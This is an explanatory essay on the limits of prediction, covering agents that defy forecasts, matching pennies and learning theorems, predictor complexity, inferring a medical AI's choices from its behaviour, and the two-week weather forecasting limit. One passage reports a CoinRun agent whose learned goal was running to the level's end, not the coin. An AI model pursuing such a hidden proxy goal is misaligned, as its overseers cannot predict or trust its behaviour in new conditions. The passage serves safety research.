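Scriven's rule for defying percentage forecasts fails when the forecast is 50%. He thought an agent could defy percentages as easily as single predictions, by turning left 30% of the time if the forecaster says it will turn left 70% of the time. But if the forecaster says 50%, the agent turns left 50% of the time and the forecast is exactly right, because ½ solves the equation $P = 1 - P$.

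The economist Herbert Simon used a similar idea to show that pollsters can sometimes publish an accurate forecast of a vote even though voters react to it. They look for a percentage that will still be correct after publication. Scriven pointed out that there may be no such percentage if the reaction is abrupt. Say that 55% of voters support a candidate, but 10% of the electorate will desert if a poll shows the candidate winning. A published forecast above 50% leads to a vote of 45%, and one of 50% or less leads to a vote of 55%, so no published forecast can be right.

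The robot can use the same trick by always turning to the side with the lower probability on the card. The forecaster then never gives the actual result a probability above 50%. For two options the Brier score is $2(1-q)^2$, where $q$ is the probability given to the actual result, so the score is at least 0.50. Equal odds also score 0.50, so no forecast can have positive skill. The same is true with more options if the agent always picks the least likely one.

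### Matching pennies

Few agents defy a forecast just for the sake of it, but opponents in a game often profit from doing so. In matching pennies, two players, A and B, each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same time. A wins a dollar from B if the pennies match and loses a dollar to B if they don't.

If A discovers that B plays heads 60% of the time, A can play heads every time and win 60% of the rounds. Any preference or pattern gives A a similar advantage. B can prevent this only by choosing at random with equal odds, and the same goes for A. When both do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which game theorists call a *Nash equilibrium*. Choosing at random protects B even from an opponent who knows exactly how B thinks, because B's thinking doesn't determine whether the penny lands heads or tails.

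The best possible forecast of B's next move is then 50% heads, which has no skill over equal odds. With uneven prizes, a forecaster can do better by knowing how often B plays heads. Suppose A gets $3 when both pennies show heads, $1 when both show tails and nothing otherwise, while B gets $1 when the pennies differ. If B plays heads with probability $q$, A expects $3q$ dollars from heads and $1 - q$ from tails. These are equal when $q = ¼$, so in equilibrium B plays heads 25% of the time. A forecaster who says 25% every round gets an average Brier score of 0.375, a skill of 0.25 over equal odds, but still can't tell which rounds will be heads.

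More options make a random opponent even harder to anticipate. In Scriven's Cold War example, the Soviet Union chooses one of two American cities to bomb, and the United States can defend only one, with a 75% chance of success. If the Soviet Union picks its target at random, the defense has a 37.5% chance of succeeding. If it picks from five cities, that chance falls to 15%.

### Why rational players may never learn to predict each other

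In the example with uneven prizes, how often B plays heads depends on A's payoffs, so B has to know them to calculate that frequency. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, asked what happens when players don't know each other's payoffs and have to learn from play.

They illustrate this with a version of matching pennies played for snacks. If both pennies show heads, B buys A an ice cream, and if both show tails, a milk shake. If they differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips. Each player knows their own tastes but not the other's. The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round:

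1. Suppose A is certain to play tails. If B predicts well, B expects this and is certain to play heads. But if A also predicts well, A expects heads and would have played heads. So if both predict well, at least one of them must be choosing at random.
2. A rational player chooses at random only when both options look exactly equally good. Even a slight difference means always playing the better one.
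3. A player's forecast in any round depends on their initial beliefs and the moves so far. There are only finitely many possible histories, so there are only finitely many forecasts the player could hold. Tastes can take any value in a continuous range, and the chance that they make the two options exactly equal under one of those forecasts is zero.
4. So neither player chooses at random, and in every round at least one of them has made a bad forecast.

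Small differences are enough to cause this. In the dollar version, suppose A privately values a win on heads at $1.01 and a win on tails at $1, while a loss still costs A $1. If B plays heads half the time, A gains half a cent per round on average by playing heads and only breaks even by playing tails, so A always plays heads. The two choices would be equally good for A only if B played heads about 49.88% of the time, and B can't know that.

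James Jordan had already used this reasoning for players who don't look ahead. Foster and Young extended it to players who plan for the future, which is harder because such players might settle into a predictable pattern. Their theorem starts with a two-player game like matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Every equilibrium of the game requires both players to randomize over all their options. A small random amount, drawn once from a continuous distribution, changes each payoff, and each player sees only their own payoffs. The players then repeat the game forever. Both maximize their expected payoffs given their forecasts, and they may use any learning rule based on the moves they observe.

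Write $p_t$ for a player's forecast that the opponent will play heads in round $t$, and $q_t$ for the probability with which the opponent actually intends to. The player learns to predict if

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - q_t)^2 \to 0$$

as the number of rounds $T$ grows. This allows occasional bad forecasts, and it doesn't require anyone to guess the result of a coin toss. Even so, Foster and Young proved that if the random changes are small enough, then for almost all payoffs at least one player never learns to predict. The published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* puts it more concretely: forecasts are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time".

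The proof shows that if both players predicted well for a long stretch, neither could expect to gain much, because each player's winnings come from the other. Neither could heavily favor one option, because the opponent would predict it and profit. Both would therefore have to randomize for many rounds in a row, which again requires exact ties, and these have probability zero.

The theorem depends on very strict rationality. A player who didn't care about half a cent could keep choosing at random, and the argument would no longer work. The theorem also covers only forecasts by the players themselves. Foster and Young note that a spectator may still find regularities. In matching pennies, if each player assumes the other will stick to their past frequencies and plays the best reply, each player's long-run frequency of heads approaches 50%. The spectator can then forecast roughly how many heads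 will appear in the next thousand rounds, even though both players keep misjudging the next round.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that rational players do learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give at least some probability to the strategies their opponents actually use. This condition is hard to meet because each player's best strategy depends on beliefs about the others. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) meets it for a very broad class of strategies using a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs which can themselves consult it. In matching pennies, the players do approach random play. This doesn't contradict Foster and Young, because payoffs in the 2025 paper's setting can't be arbitrary real numbers and the oracle can make two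 options exactly equal. A real computer could only approximate the oracle, and there would be no way to tell how close the approximation was.

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, shows that AI agents that learn in a suitable way will eventually come close to an equilibrium of a repeated game. But the proof leaves out games that have no equilibrium without randomizing, such as rock-paper-scissors and the hardest case for prediction, matching pennies.

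### How complex a predictor has to be

The computer scientist Shane Legg applied the diagonal construction to prediction in general in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He considered programs that print an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and predictors that guess each digit from the ones before it. A predictor can use unlimited time and data, and it learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

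Every predictor fails completely on some sequence. To construct one, take the predictor's program and add a few lines that run it on the digits so far and print the opposite of its guess. The new program is only slightly longer than the predictor. If the predictor takes 10,000 bits and the extra lines take 100, it fails on a sequence with a complexity of at most 10,100 bits, so it can't learn every sequence up to that level. More generally, if a predictor $p$ can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$, then

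$$K(p) \geq n - c,$$

where $K(p)$ is the predictor's complexity and $c$ is a constant that covers the extra lines. A predictor only slightly more complex than $n$ is enough, so the bound is nearly exact.

The theorem leaves open whether a person can predict an AI more complex than they are, because it is about predicting *every* sequence up to a given complexity. A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program that prints the same million random digits over and over has to be long, because it contains those digits, but a short predictor that looks for repetition will still learn the sequence.

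Legg also proved that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose $n$th digit, from some point on, takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute. The predictor tries all the short programs and uses the first one that matches the digits so far. An agent that acts at a reasonable speed easily meets this condition, so a forecaster with unlimited computing power wouldn't need to be complex to predict it. Actual forecasters have limited computing power, and by the hundredth digit, Legg's predictor would need up to about $10^{60}$ steps for a single guess.

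The same kind of limit applies when computing time counts as part of complexity, because reversing a guess takes almost no time. So for any forecaster with limited computing power, some sequence takes only slightly more work to produce than the forecasts do, and the forecaster always gets it wrong. This is the worst case, and someone has to construct it from that forecaster's method. An ordinary agent, built for some other purpose, may be much easier to predict. Complexity is also not the same as capability. A long list of random digits is complex and can't do anything, while a fairly short chess program may beat the person who wrote it.

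### Unpredictable without being smarter

An agent that reacts to a forecast can defeat it without being more capable than the forecaster. The toy robot is worse than its forecaster at almost everything, and Foster and Young's players are equally rational. Vinge's principle does require a more capable agent, but that agent needn't know that anyone is making a forecast, so the two problems have different remedies. A faster computer or a copy of the program would have helped someone predict Deep Blue, but neither helps a forecaster who has to show the robot the card. Hiding the card solves that problem, but it wouldn't have made Deep Blue's moves easier to find. A more capable agent that also wants to avoid prediction is harder to predict than either, because it may work out the forecast even when nobody reveals it.

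A storm follows the same path whether or not meteorologists publish their predictions, but people who hear a prediction may change what happens next. Scriven noted that predicting a comet's return might prompt someone to destroy it. Likewise, a flood warning can falsify a forecast of how many people will drown.

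## What a medical AI's past choices reveal about new conditions

An agent that ignores forecasts can still become unpredictable when its surroundings change. A thermostat that has kept a room at 20°C for years will probably do so tomorrow if it stays connected to a heater. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines connecting it to an air conditioner instead. Whenever the room gets colder, the thermostat turns up the air conditioner, which makes the room colder still. A forecast based on the old record fails once the wiring changes, no matter how long that record is.

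In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked what an observer can infer about an agent's choices in one environment from its behaviour in another. Their main example is an AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease. It picks the one it expects to cure more patients, based on its own beliefs about how the disease works. The observer can't see those beliefs, and they may be wrong.

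### Rules, interventions and grounding

A *structural causal model* has one rule for each variable, which calculates it from other variables and hidden factors. The model also includes the probabilities of the hidden factors. In the medical example, the variables are treatment (0 or 1), blood pressure (0 or 1) and recovery (yes or no). The hidden factor is the patient's type, which stands for everything else that matters, such as fitness. One rule sets blood pressure from the patient's type, and another sets recovery from type, blood pressure and treatment.

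An *intervention* replaces one rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules alone. Suppose patients start taking a second drug that sets their blood pressure to 1 whatever their type. We can normally infer something about a patient's type from a blood pressure of 1, but not if the drug caused it. Levine compares this to smoke, which is normally a sign of fire, but not when it comes from a smoke machine.

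Bellot and colleagues use one such model for the real world and another for the AI's beliefs, which they call its world model. They claim only that the AI acts as if it contained a list of rules.

An AI is *grounded* in an environment if its world model gives the right probabilities for what follows each action there. A grounded medical AI correctly predicts how often patients with each blood pressure recover on each treatment. It may still be wrong about why they recover, and so about what would happen if a drug changed their blood pressure. Grounding is an assumption, most plausible for an AI that learned by trial and error in that environment. The observer also needs results for both treatments, so the AI must have tried each often enough.

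The AI's choices add little to this method. The observer learns from the results how well each treatment works, then assumes the AI has learned the same thing. A randomized trial would work just as well if the AI had also learned from it.

### Two world models with the same record

The example has five equally common types of patient. The table gives two world models, A and B, that the AI might have. In each pair of answers, the first is for treatment 0 and the second is for treatment 1.

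| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Recovery without the drug (A and B) | Recovery with the drug (A) | Recovery with the drug (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| **Recovery rate** | | **0.4 / 0.6** | **0.2 / 0.8** | **0.8 / 0.4** |

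Without the drug, the two models are the same for every type of patient, so they imply the same statistics, and recording a million more patients wouldn't help the observer tell them apart. An AI with either model gives treatment 1 because it expects 60% of patients to recover with it, compared with 40% otherwise.

Once the drug fixes blood pressure at 1, treatment 1 is still better under model A (80% of patients recover, versus 20% with treatment 0), but treatment 0 is now better under model B (80% versus 40%). If model A is correct, an AI with model B will switch to treatment 0 with no warning in its earlier record, and only 20% of its patients will recover when 80% could have.

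The models disagree only about types 2, 3 and 5. Types 1 and 4 already had a blood pressure of 1, so the drug makes no difference to them. But nobody has seen the other three types with a blood pressure of 1, so the record doesn't show what would happen to them.

### Ruling out an action

The observer can still work out a range for each treatment. In the record, 40% of patients had a blood pressure of 1. All of them would recover on treatment 1, and half would recover on treatment 0. Any number of the remaining 60% might recover once they take the drug. So the AI may expect treatment 1 to cure from 40% to 100% of patients, and treatment 0 from 20% to 80%.

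Bellot and colleagues call the difference between what the AI expects from two actions its *preference gap*. The gap in favor of treatment 1 could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 or as high as 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Without the record, it could be anywhere from −1 to 1. The record narrows the range, but not enough to show which treatment the AI prefers.

An agent is *weakly predictable* in the new conditions if the observer can rule out at least one action, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. With only two treatments, the two are equivalent. If the AI were choosing among four doses, one of them lethal, ruling out the lethal dose would be a useful safety guarantee even if the observer couldn't predict which of the other three it would pick.

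Their first theorem covers interventions that set a variable to a known value. The observer can rule out an action exactly when its best case is worse than some other action's worst case. If the AI chooses without seeing anything about the individual patient, it will avoid action $d^*$ if some other action $d$ satisfies

$$P_d(z, \text{recovery}) > P_{d^*}(z, \text{recovery}) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z).$$

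Here $z$ is the value the intervention sets, and $P_d$ stands for the recorded probabilities under action $d$. The left side is the worst case for $d$, and the right side is the best case for $d^*$. In the example, treatment 0 can't be ruled out because 0.4 is less than 0.2 + 0.6. When no pair of actions passes this test, every action is best under some world model that fits the record, and further analysis of the same data can't rule any of them out.

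The test is easier to pass if the new conditions were already common. Suppose 80% of patients had a blood pressure of 1 before the drug arrived, with the same recovery rates among them. Treatment 1 would cure at least 80% of patients, and treatment 0 at most 40% + 20% = 60%, so the observer could rule out treatment 0. With these recovery rates, the observer can do this only if more than two-thirds of patients had a blood pressure of 1. If half or fewer did, the observer can't rule out either treatment, even if treatment 1 had cured every patient with that blood pressure and treatment 0 had cured none.

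The AI's competence makes its choice easier to forecast here. In the 80% version, the observer can rule out treatment 0 only because the AI knows how well the treatments work and acts on that knowledge. A careless AI might choose either treatment. For example, if it overlooked differences smaller than 25 percentage points, the guaranteed 20-point advantage would not be enough to rule out treatment 0.

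This is consistent with Vinge's principle because the observer here can prove that treatment 0 is worse. A club player watching Deep Blue often can't tell a blunder from a brilliant sacrifice, so knowing that Deep Blue avoids blunders rules out fewer moves. The medical observer also sees everything the AI's choice depends on. A more capable AI might notice symptoms missing from the record, and the theorem wouldn't cover its choices.

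### Vague changes and extra records

The drug is an unusually well-defined change. Often an AI will know only that something is different, for example that blood pressure depends on patient type in some other way at a new hospital. Bellot and colleagues' third theorem covers changes for which only the affected variables are specified. In that case the observer can't rule out any action, whatever the record contains. The AI might believe that every patient in the new hospital has the blood pressure at which treatment 1 fails, or that they all have the one at which it works, so the preference gap could be anything from −1 to 1.

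Such a belief would be strange. The theorem shows only that the record can't rule it out, not that any real AI would hold it.

Partial information about the change helps somewhat. Suppose the AI and the observer both know that 90% of the new hospital's patients have a blood pressure of 1, compared with 40% before. For those patients, the gap in favor of treatment 1 must be at least about −0.56, which still leaves both treatments possible.

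Records from several environments help more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new clinic will set every patient's blood pressure and diet. At the original hospital, 60% of patients already had the blood pressure and diet that the clinic will impose. Treatment 1 cured all of them, and treatment 0 cured half. At the clinic, treatment 1 will cure at least 60% of patients. Treatment 0 will cure at most 70%, which is half of that 60% plus all of the remaining 40%. The AI could therefore choose either treatment.

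A second hospital imposed the same diet but left blood pressure alone. There, 75% of patients had the right blood pressure, with the same recovery rates among them. These results raise the worst case for treatment 1 to 75% and lower the best case for treatment 0 to 62.5%, so the observer can rule out treatment 0. This works only if the AI is grounded in the second hospital too, because results it never learned from don't constrain its beliefs.

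The second theorem generalizes this. The observer can take one action's worst case from one environment and another action's best case from a different environment, using whichever figures are most informative. An additional record can narrow the range but never widens it.

Knowing something about the causes can also narrow it. In the example, a patient's type affects both blood pressure and recovery, so patients whose blood pressure is naturally 1 aren't representative of everyone who takes the drug. If the AI and the observer both knew that no such hidden factor existed, they could apply those patients' recovery rates to everyone. Treatment 1 would then be better, with a recovery rate of 100% versus 50%, and the observer could predict the AI's choice.

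### Mistaken beliefs and different goals

The AI's beliefs may not match the record exactly, and its goal may differ slightly from the one the observer assumes. Bellot and colleagues calculated how much wider the range becomes in each case. The observer can rule out one treatment only if the other treatment's worst-case gap is above zero.

| Assumption about the AI | Worst-case gap for treatment 1 | Worst-case gap for treatment 0 |
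|---|---|---|
| Its beliefs match the record | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Its beliefs are slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues a closely related goal | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It pursues an unknown goal | −1 | −1 |

"Slightly wrong" means the AI may misplace up to 10 percentage points of probability for each treatment. The figures in that row come from sampling possible beliefs at random, which tends to miss the extremes. Direct calculation gives −0.60 and −0.90.

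In the third row, the AI aims at its own notion of health instead of the medical test the observer uses to measure recovery. When the test shows that a patient has recovered, the AI counts that patient as healthy at least 90% of the time. But it might also count some patients as healthy when the test doesn't show recovery, so the worst case for treatment 1 would still be −0.60 even if the 90% were 100%.

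A difference in goals can stay hidden for a long time. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game where it must avoid obstacles and reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent seeking the coin would have looked the same as one seeking the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

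Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Such levels let an observer see which goal the agent is pursuing, and training on them also changes which goal it learns.

In practice, agents may be more orderly than the worst case allows. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colors in simple mazes. They then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects, most of which it had never seen in training. The training didn't require consistent preferences between such objects, but the agents mostly had them. The researchers used three-quarters of the pairs to give each object a score, much like an Elo rating. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

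Those scores came from watching the agents in the new mazes. Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It uses regularities such as that goals learned early in training tend to persist after a later stage with a different goal. An observer who sees only the finished agent's behavior doesn't know its training history.

### Testing the agent instead of watching it

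An observer who can run experiments on the AI can learn much more than one who only watches. Suppose the observer tells the medical AI that a fraction $α$ of patients will take the blood pressure drug, and asks it to choose one treatment for everybody. Under model A, treatment 1 is better with or without the drug, so the AI always chooses it. Under model B, treatment 1 is better by 0.2 without the drug and worse by 0.4 with it, so its overall advantage is

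$$0.2(1-α) - 0.4α = 0.2 - 0.6α.$$

This is zero when $α = ⅓$, so an AI with model B switches to treatment 0 when more than a third of patients take the drug. An observer who sees it switch at that point can infer that it expects treatment 1 to be worse by 0.4 for patients on the drug.

Levine describes this method, which comes from an earlier proof by Richens and Everitt. They showed that if an agent adapts well to a wide enough range of interventions, its choices reveal an approximate causal model of the parts of its environment that matter to its goal. Someone who only wanted to know what the AI would do if everyone took the drug could set $α$ to 1 and see. The switching point is useful because it measures one of the AI's beliefs, which may help predict its choices in untested conditions.

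*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that can pursue many different goals on request. The experimenter offers a choice between two goals, and the agent's first action shows which one it treats as easier. In a version from *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the goals might be to make something happen exactly five times or exactly six times in nine tries. If the agent chooses six over five and six over seven, it acts as if each try has a 60% to 70% chance of success. Using more tries narrows this range.

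Lu and colleagues argue that real agents are good at some parts of a task and bad at others, and that the method can recover accurate beliefs from their choices only about the parts they are good at. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the original result to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random.

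The experimenter also has to know what the agent wants. Levine notes that behavior alone can't reveal both an agent's goals and its beliefs without further assumptions. An AI that always gives treatment 1 might want to cure patients and believe the treatment works, or it might equally want them to stay ill and believe the treatment fails. Grounding rules out the second explanation in the original hospital, but not in conditions where the AI has no experience.

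### Agents and evidence outside the theorems

Bellot and colleagues' framework doesn't cover some agents, such as an AI trained never to take actions that it considers harmful, even when those actions have the highest expected utility. It also leaves out feedback, such as when a treatment changes a patient's blood pressure, which then changes the next treatment. And the theorems assume that the observer knows the recorded probabilities exactly, but a real hospital can only estimate them from a limited number of patients.

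The framework also leaves out anything the AI says about its own plans, an omission that matters mostly for language models. It assumes the observer can't examine the AI's internals, so the limits don't apply to an observer who can. If that observer could tell whether the AI's beliefs match model A or model B, they could predict its choice once patients start taking the drug.

Without that kind of evidence, the theorems show which actions are possible but not how likely each one is. An observer who considers model A three times as likely as model B could give treatment 1 a 75% chance. But the two models fit the record equally well, so the reason for preferring A has to come from outside the record, such as from the AI's training history.

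## The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Someone predicting a medical AI's choices has to worry about new conditions. Weather forecasters deal with the same atmosphere and physics every day, but their forecasts still get worse the further ahead they reach. Meteorologists usually put the limit of useful forecasts for day-to-day weather outside the tropics at about two weeks.

### Measuring the horizon

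Meteorologists often compare forecasts using the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its sea-level value. This height averages roughly 5.5 km, and maps of it show the large-scale flow that steers storms.

A forecast map could look accurate just because it shows that this height is greater over the tropics than over the poles, which is true every day. Meteorologists therefore subtract the climate average for each place and date. What remains is the *anomaly*. The *anomaly correlation* measures how well the forecast pattern of anomalies matches the observed one:

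$$\text{ACC} = \frac{\sum_i w_i f_i o_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i f_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i o_i^2}}$$

Here $f_i$ and $o_i$ are the forecast and observed anomalies at place $i$, after subtracting each map's overall average, and $w_i$ is the area that the place represents. Suppose a map has four regions of equal size. The forecast anomalies are +60, −40, +20 and −40 meters, and the observed ones are +80, −20, −40 and −20. The forecast has the wrong sign in the third region, and the correlation is 0.70, compared with 1 for a perfect match.

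By convention, a forecast is useful while the correlation stays above 0.6. In *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) estimated that forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) model were useful for about 10 days, up from 7 days three decades earlier.

The 0.6 threshold is less arbitrary than it looks. If the forecast anomalies are as large on average as the observed ones, then

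$$\text{mean squared error} = 2\sigma^2(1 - \text{ACC}),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the anomalies. Someone who always forecasts the climate average has an error of $\sigma^2$, so a detailed forecast only ties with that baseline at a correlation of 0.5. At 0.6, its skill is 0.2. When the correlation reaches zero, the error is $2\sigma^2$, the same as between two days picked at random from the same season. The error then stops growing, which meteorologists call *saturation*. A saturated forecast is worse than the climate average because it describes particular storms with no basis for doing so.

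Researchers can also mark the horizon by saturation, and they usually do so when studying the intrinsic limit, the horizon that would remain with nearly perfect data and models. Because nobody has such data, they run a model twice from slightly different starting points and treat one run as the real weather. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz described this as common practice (Lorenz, 1982). The method works only if errors grow in the model as they do in the atmosphere.

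### Why better observations add only a few days

Suppose errors double every two days and saturate at 32 times their initial size. Reaching that level takes five doublings, so the horizon is 10 days. If better instruments halve the initial error, it takes six doublings, and the horizon is 12 days. In general,

$$\text{horizon} = T \log_2 \frac{S}{E_0},$$

where $T$ is the doubling time, $S$ the saturated error and $E_0$ the initial error. A horizon of 30 days would require an initial error 1,024 times smaller than the original one.

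That would be extremely hard, but the formula contains no intrinsic limit. Lorenz's 1963 model of chaos, which has only three equations, behaves this way. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains that a forecaster using that model can predict as far ahead as they like if they make the initial error small enough.

The atmosphere may be less forgiving. Zhang and colleagues fitted their results with a modified version of an equation that Lorenz proposed in 1982:

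$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} = (\alpha\varepsilon + \beta)(1 - \varepsilon).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the energy of the error in the winds, as a fraction of its saturated level. The $\alpha$ term produces the familiar doubling, and the last factor slows growth near saturation. The $\beta$ term keeps adding error even when $\varepsilon$ is almost zero. Zhang and colleagues interpret this term as error spreading from small-scale processes such as clouds.

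The next table shows how much difference $\beta$ makes. It uses invented values: $\alpha$ is 0.35 per day, which doubles small errors about every two days, and $\beta$ is either zero or 0.01 per day.

| Initial error, as a share of saturation | Days to 90% of saturation, β = 0 | Days to 90% of saturation, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.6 | 11.6 |
| 0.1% | 26.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.001% | 39.2 | 16.1 |
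| 0 | never | 16.1 |

With $\beta$ included, the first hundredfold reduction adds more than four days, and eliminating the remaining error adds about two hours.

A good fit to such a curve doesn't prove where the error came from. Peña (2026), in *When is logistic error growth a spectral reduction?*, constructed two cases in which the total error follows exactly the same curve but is divided differently between two scales. The example has no $\beta$ term, but the same caution seems to apply here. To show that small-scale errors limit large-scale forecasts, researchers have to examine the error at each scale separately.

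### Lorenz's argument for a finite limit

Lorenz argued in 1969 that the limit exists because the atmosphere has motions of many sizes. He explained the idea informally in a 1972 talk about whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could cause a tornado in Texas. Errors in the position of large weather systems double in about three days, but errors in the position of individual clouds double within hours or less. Once the errors in the clouds are large enough, they cause errors in the larger systems. Lorenz (1972) called this last step less firmly established than the others.

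A simplified version of the argument starts with the time an eddy takes to turn over. In the standard theory of turbulence, which *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) reviews, an eddy of size $\ell$ has a speed proportional to $\ell^{1/3}$. The turnover time is size divided by speed, so it is proportional to $\ell^{2/3}$. Lorenz assumed that an error takes about this long to spread to eddies twice as large.

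Each step down in size therefore takes $2^{-2/3}$, or about 0.63, times as long as the step above it. If the largest step takes a time $T$, the total for an error that starts at an infinitely small scale is

$$T\,(1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + 0.63^3 + \dots) = \frac{T}{1 - 0.63} \approx 2.7\,T.$$

Palmer used this series in an earlier paper, *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect*. The series has infinitely many steps, but the small ones are so quick that they add almost nothing to the total time.

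Suppose errors take five days to spread from a scale of 2,000 km to 4,000 km. If forecasters had perfect observations of everything larger than 125 km, errors from below that size would reach the 4,000 km scale in 12.2 days. Perfect observations down to 4 km would extend this to 13.4 days. Extending them to 4 meters, which would mean measuring every gust around every house, would add only about three hours, for a limit of 13.5 days.

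The result depends on how the atmosphere's energy is distributed across scales. Suppose the energy at wavenumber $k$ (the number of waves that fit in a given distance) is proportional to $k^{-n}$. *Chaotic measures as an alternative to spectral measures for analysing turbulent flow* (2024) then gives Lorenz's time for each step as proportional to $k^{(n-3)/2}$. The calculation above uses $n = 5/3$. If $n$ were 3 at every scale, all the steps would take equally long, and forecasters could gain unlimited time by observing ever smaller motions. In the real atmosphere, $n$ is close to 3 for large weather systems and closer to 5/3 below a few hundred kilometers. The total time is therefore still finite, but the largest steps shrink less regularly than in the example.

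Palmer stresses how different this is from ordinary chaos. Perfect knowledge would allow a perfect forecast beyond the limit, but any error, however small, would rule out even a nearly perfect one. When Palmer wrote in 2024, nobody had proved that the exact equations of fluid flow behave this way. Palmer linked the question to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which asks whether those equations always have smooth, unique solutions.

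Lorenz also searched past weather records for *analogues*, pairs of days with similar weather maps, and treated the difference between them as an initial error. The records were too short to contain very close pairs. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (Granero Belinchon, Bourgoin and Dubrulle, 2026) applied the method to wind-tunnel data from a probe that recorded air speed 25,000 times per second for 1,000 seconds. The error grew exponentially at first, then more slowly, as a power of the elapsed time, and finally levelled off, as turbulence theory predicts. In theory the middle stage shouldn't depend on the initial error, but in the data it did, which the researchers attribute to rare events in the flow. The results support the general picture of how errors grow in turbulence, but a wind tunnel has no storms or clouds, so they can't show how many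 days ahead weather can be forecast.

### Where the two weeks came from

The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's 1969 argument. It comes from a 1966 report by a US National Academy of Sciences panel, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, on whether a worldwide weather-observing program was feasible. Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, trace how the panel arrived at it. In the model the panel considered most realistic, errors doubled in about five days. It concluded that the limit was "about two weeks in the winter and somewhat longer in the summer".

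Results varied widely between experiments. In one set, the model lost all predictability in the Northern Hemisphere after 19, 26 or 29 days, depending on the form of the initial error. In another model, small errors grew slowly for the first 30 days because its weather was mostly periodic, then doubled every six or seven days.

If the error in a forecast doubles every five days, it grows about sevenfold in two weeks. Two weeks is therefore the horizon only if the initial error is about a seventh of the level at which it stops growing. A smaller initial error would give a longer horizon, so the five-day doubling time was not in itself evidence for an intrinsic limit.

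Lorenz (1975) pointed out that theory shows predictability must eventually run out but not how quickly, so the figure depends on the model. In his 1969 model, errors doubled in two to three days, but he put the intrinsic limit that year at "perhaps three weeks" and warned that this rested on assumptions he couldn't rigorously defend. The model left out friction and the temperature contrasts that feed storms outside the tropics. Shen and colleagues compare the two-week limit to Moore's law in computing, as a reasonable extrapolation from early results rather than a law of physics.

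### Nearly perfect forecasts in a modern model

Zhang and colleagues estimated the limit again with far better models. They ran ECMWF's 9 km model for 20 days from six starting dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. For each date, they made ten runs with realistic differences in the starting conditions and ten with differences only a tenth as large. Because they compared runs of the same model with each other, model errors did not affect the results.

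The runs became as different as random weather after 10–12 days with realistic initial errors, and after 14–15 days with the smaller errors. Comparing the forecasts with observations gave similar horizons. The anomaly correlation fell to 0.6 after about 10 days with realistic errors, and after 13–15 days with the smaller ones.

Reducing the initial error by 90% extended the forecast range by up to five days. The smaller errors took only three or four days to grow to the size of today's observation errors, and then grew in the same way. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a 20% reduction would add one day and a 50% reduction two. According to their fitted equation, cutting the error below a tenth of today's would add perhaps a few more hours.

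Forecasts for early January 2016 illustrate the loss of predictability. Northern Europe was unusually cold then, while most of the United States was normal or slightly warm. A 15-day forecast missed the cold in Europe. Another run, from an almost identical starting point, predicted slightly warm weather in Europe and extreme cold in most of the United States.

The maps also show the errors growing roughly as Lorenz described. After one day, the differences appeared mainly where it was raining. After three days, they had spread throughout the midlatitudes. They saturated first at small scales, in less than 3 days for features under 200 km across, less than 5 days for those under 400 km and less than 10 days for those under 1,000 km. The two-week limit therefore applies to large weather systems, and a thunderstorm becomes unpredictable much sooner.

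A 3 km American model gave similar results, but Zhang and colleagues could run only one pair of 10-day simulations with it. Six starting dates in two periods are also a small sample. Žagar and Szunyogh criticized the study's methodology, and *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020) maintained that forecasts could still reach up to five days further ahead. A more basic problem is that the experiment measures error growth in models. If future models include more small-scale motion, errors may grow faster in them and the limit may be shorter, though Zhang and colleagues don't rule out the opposite.

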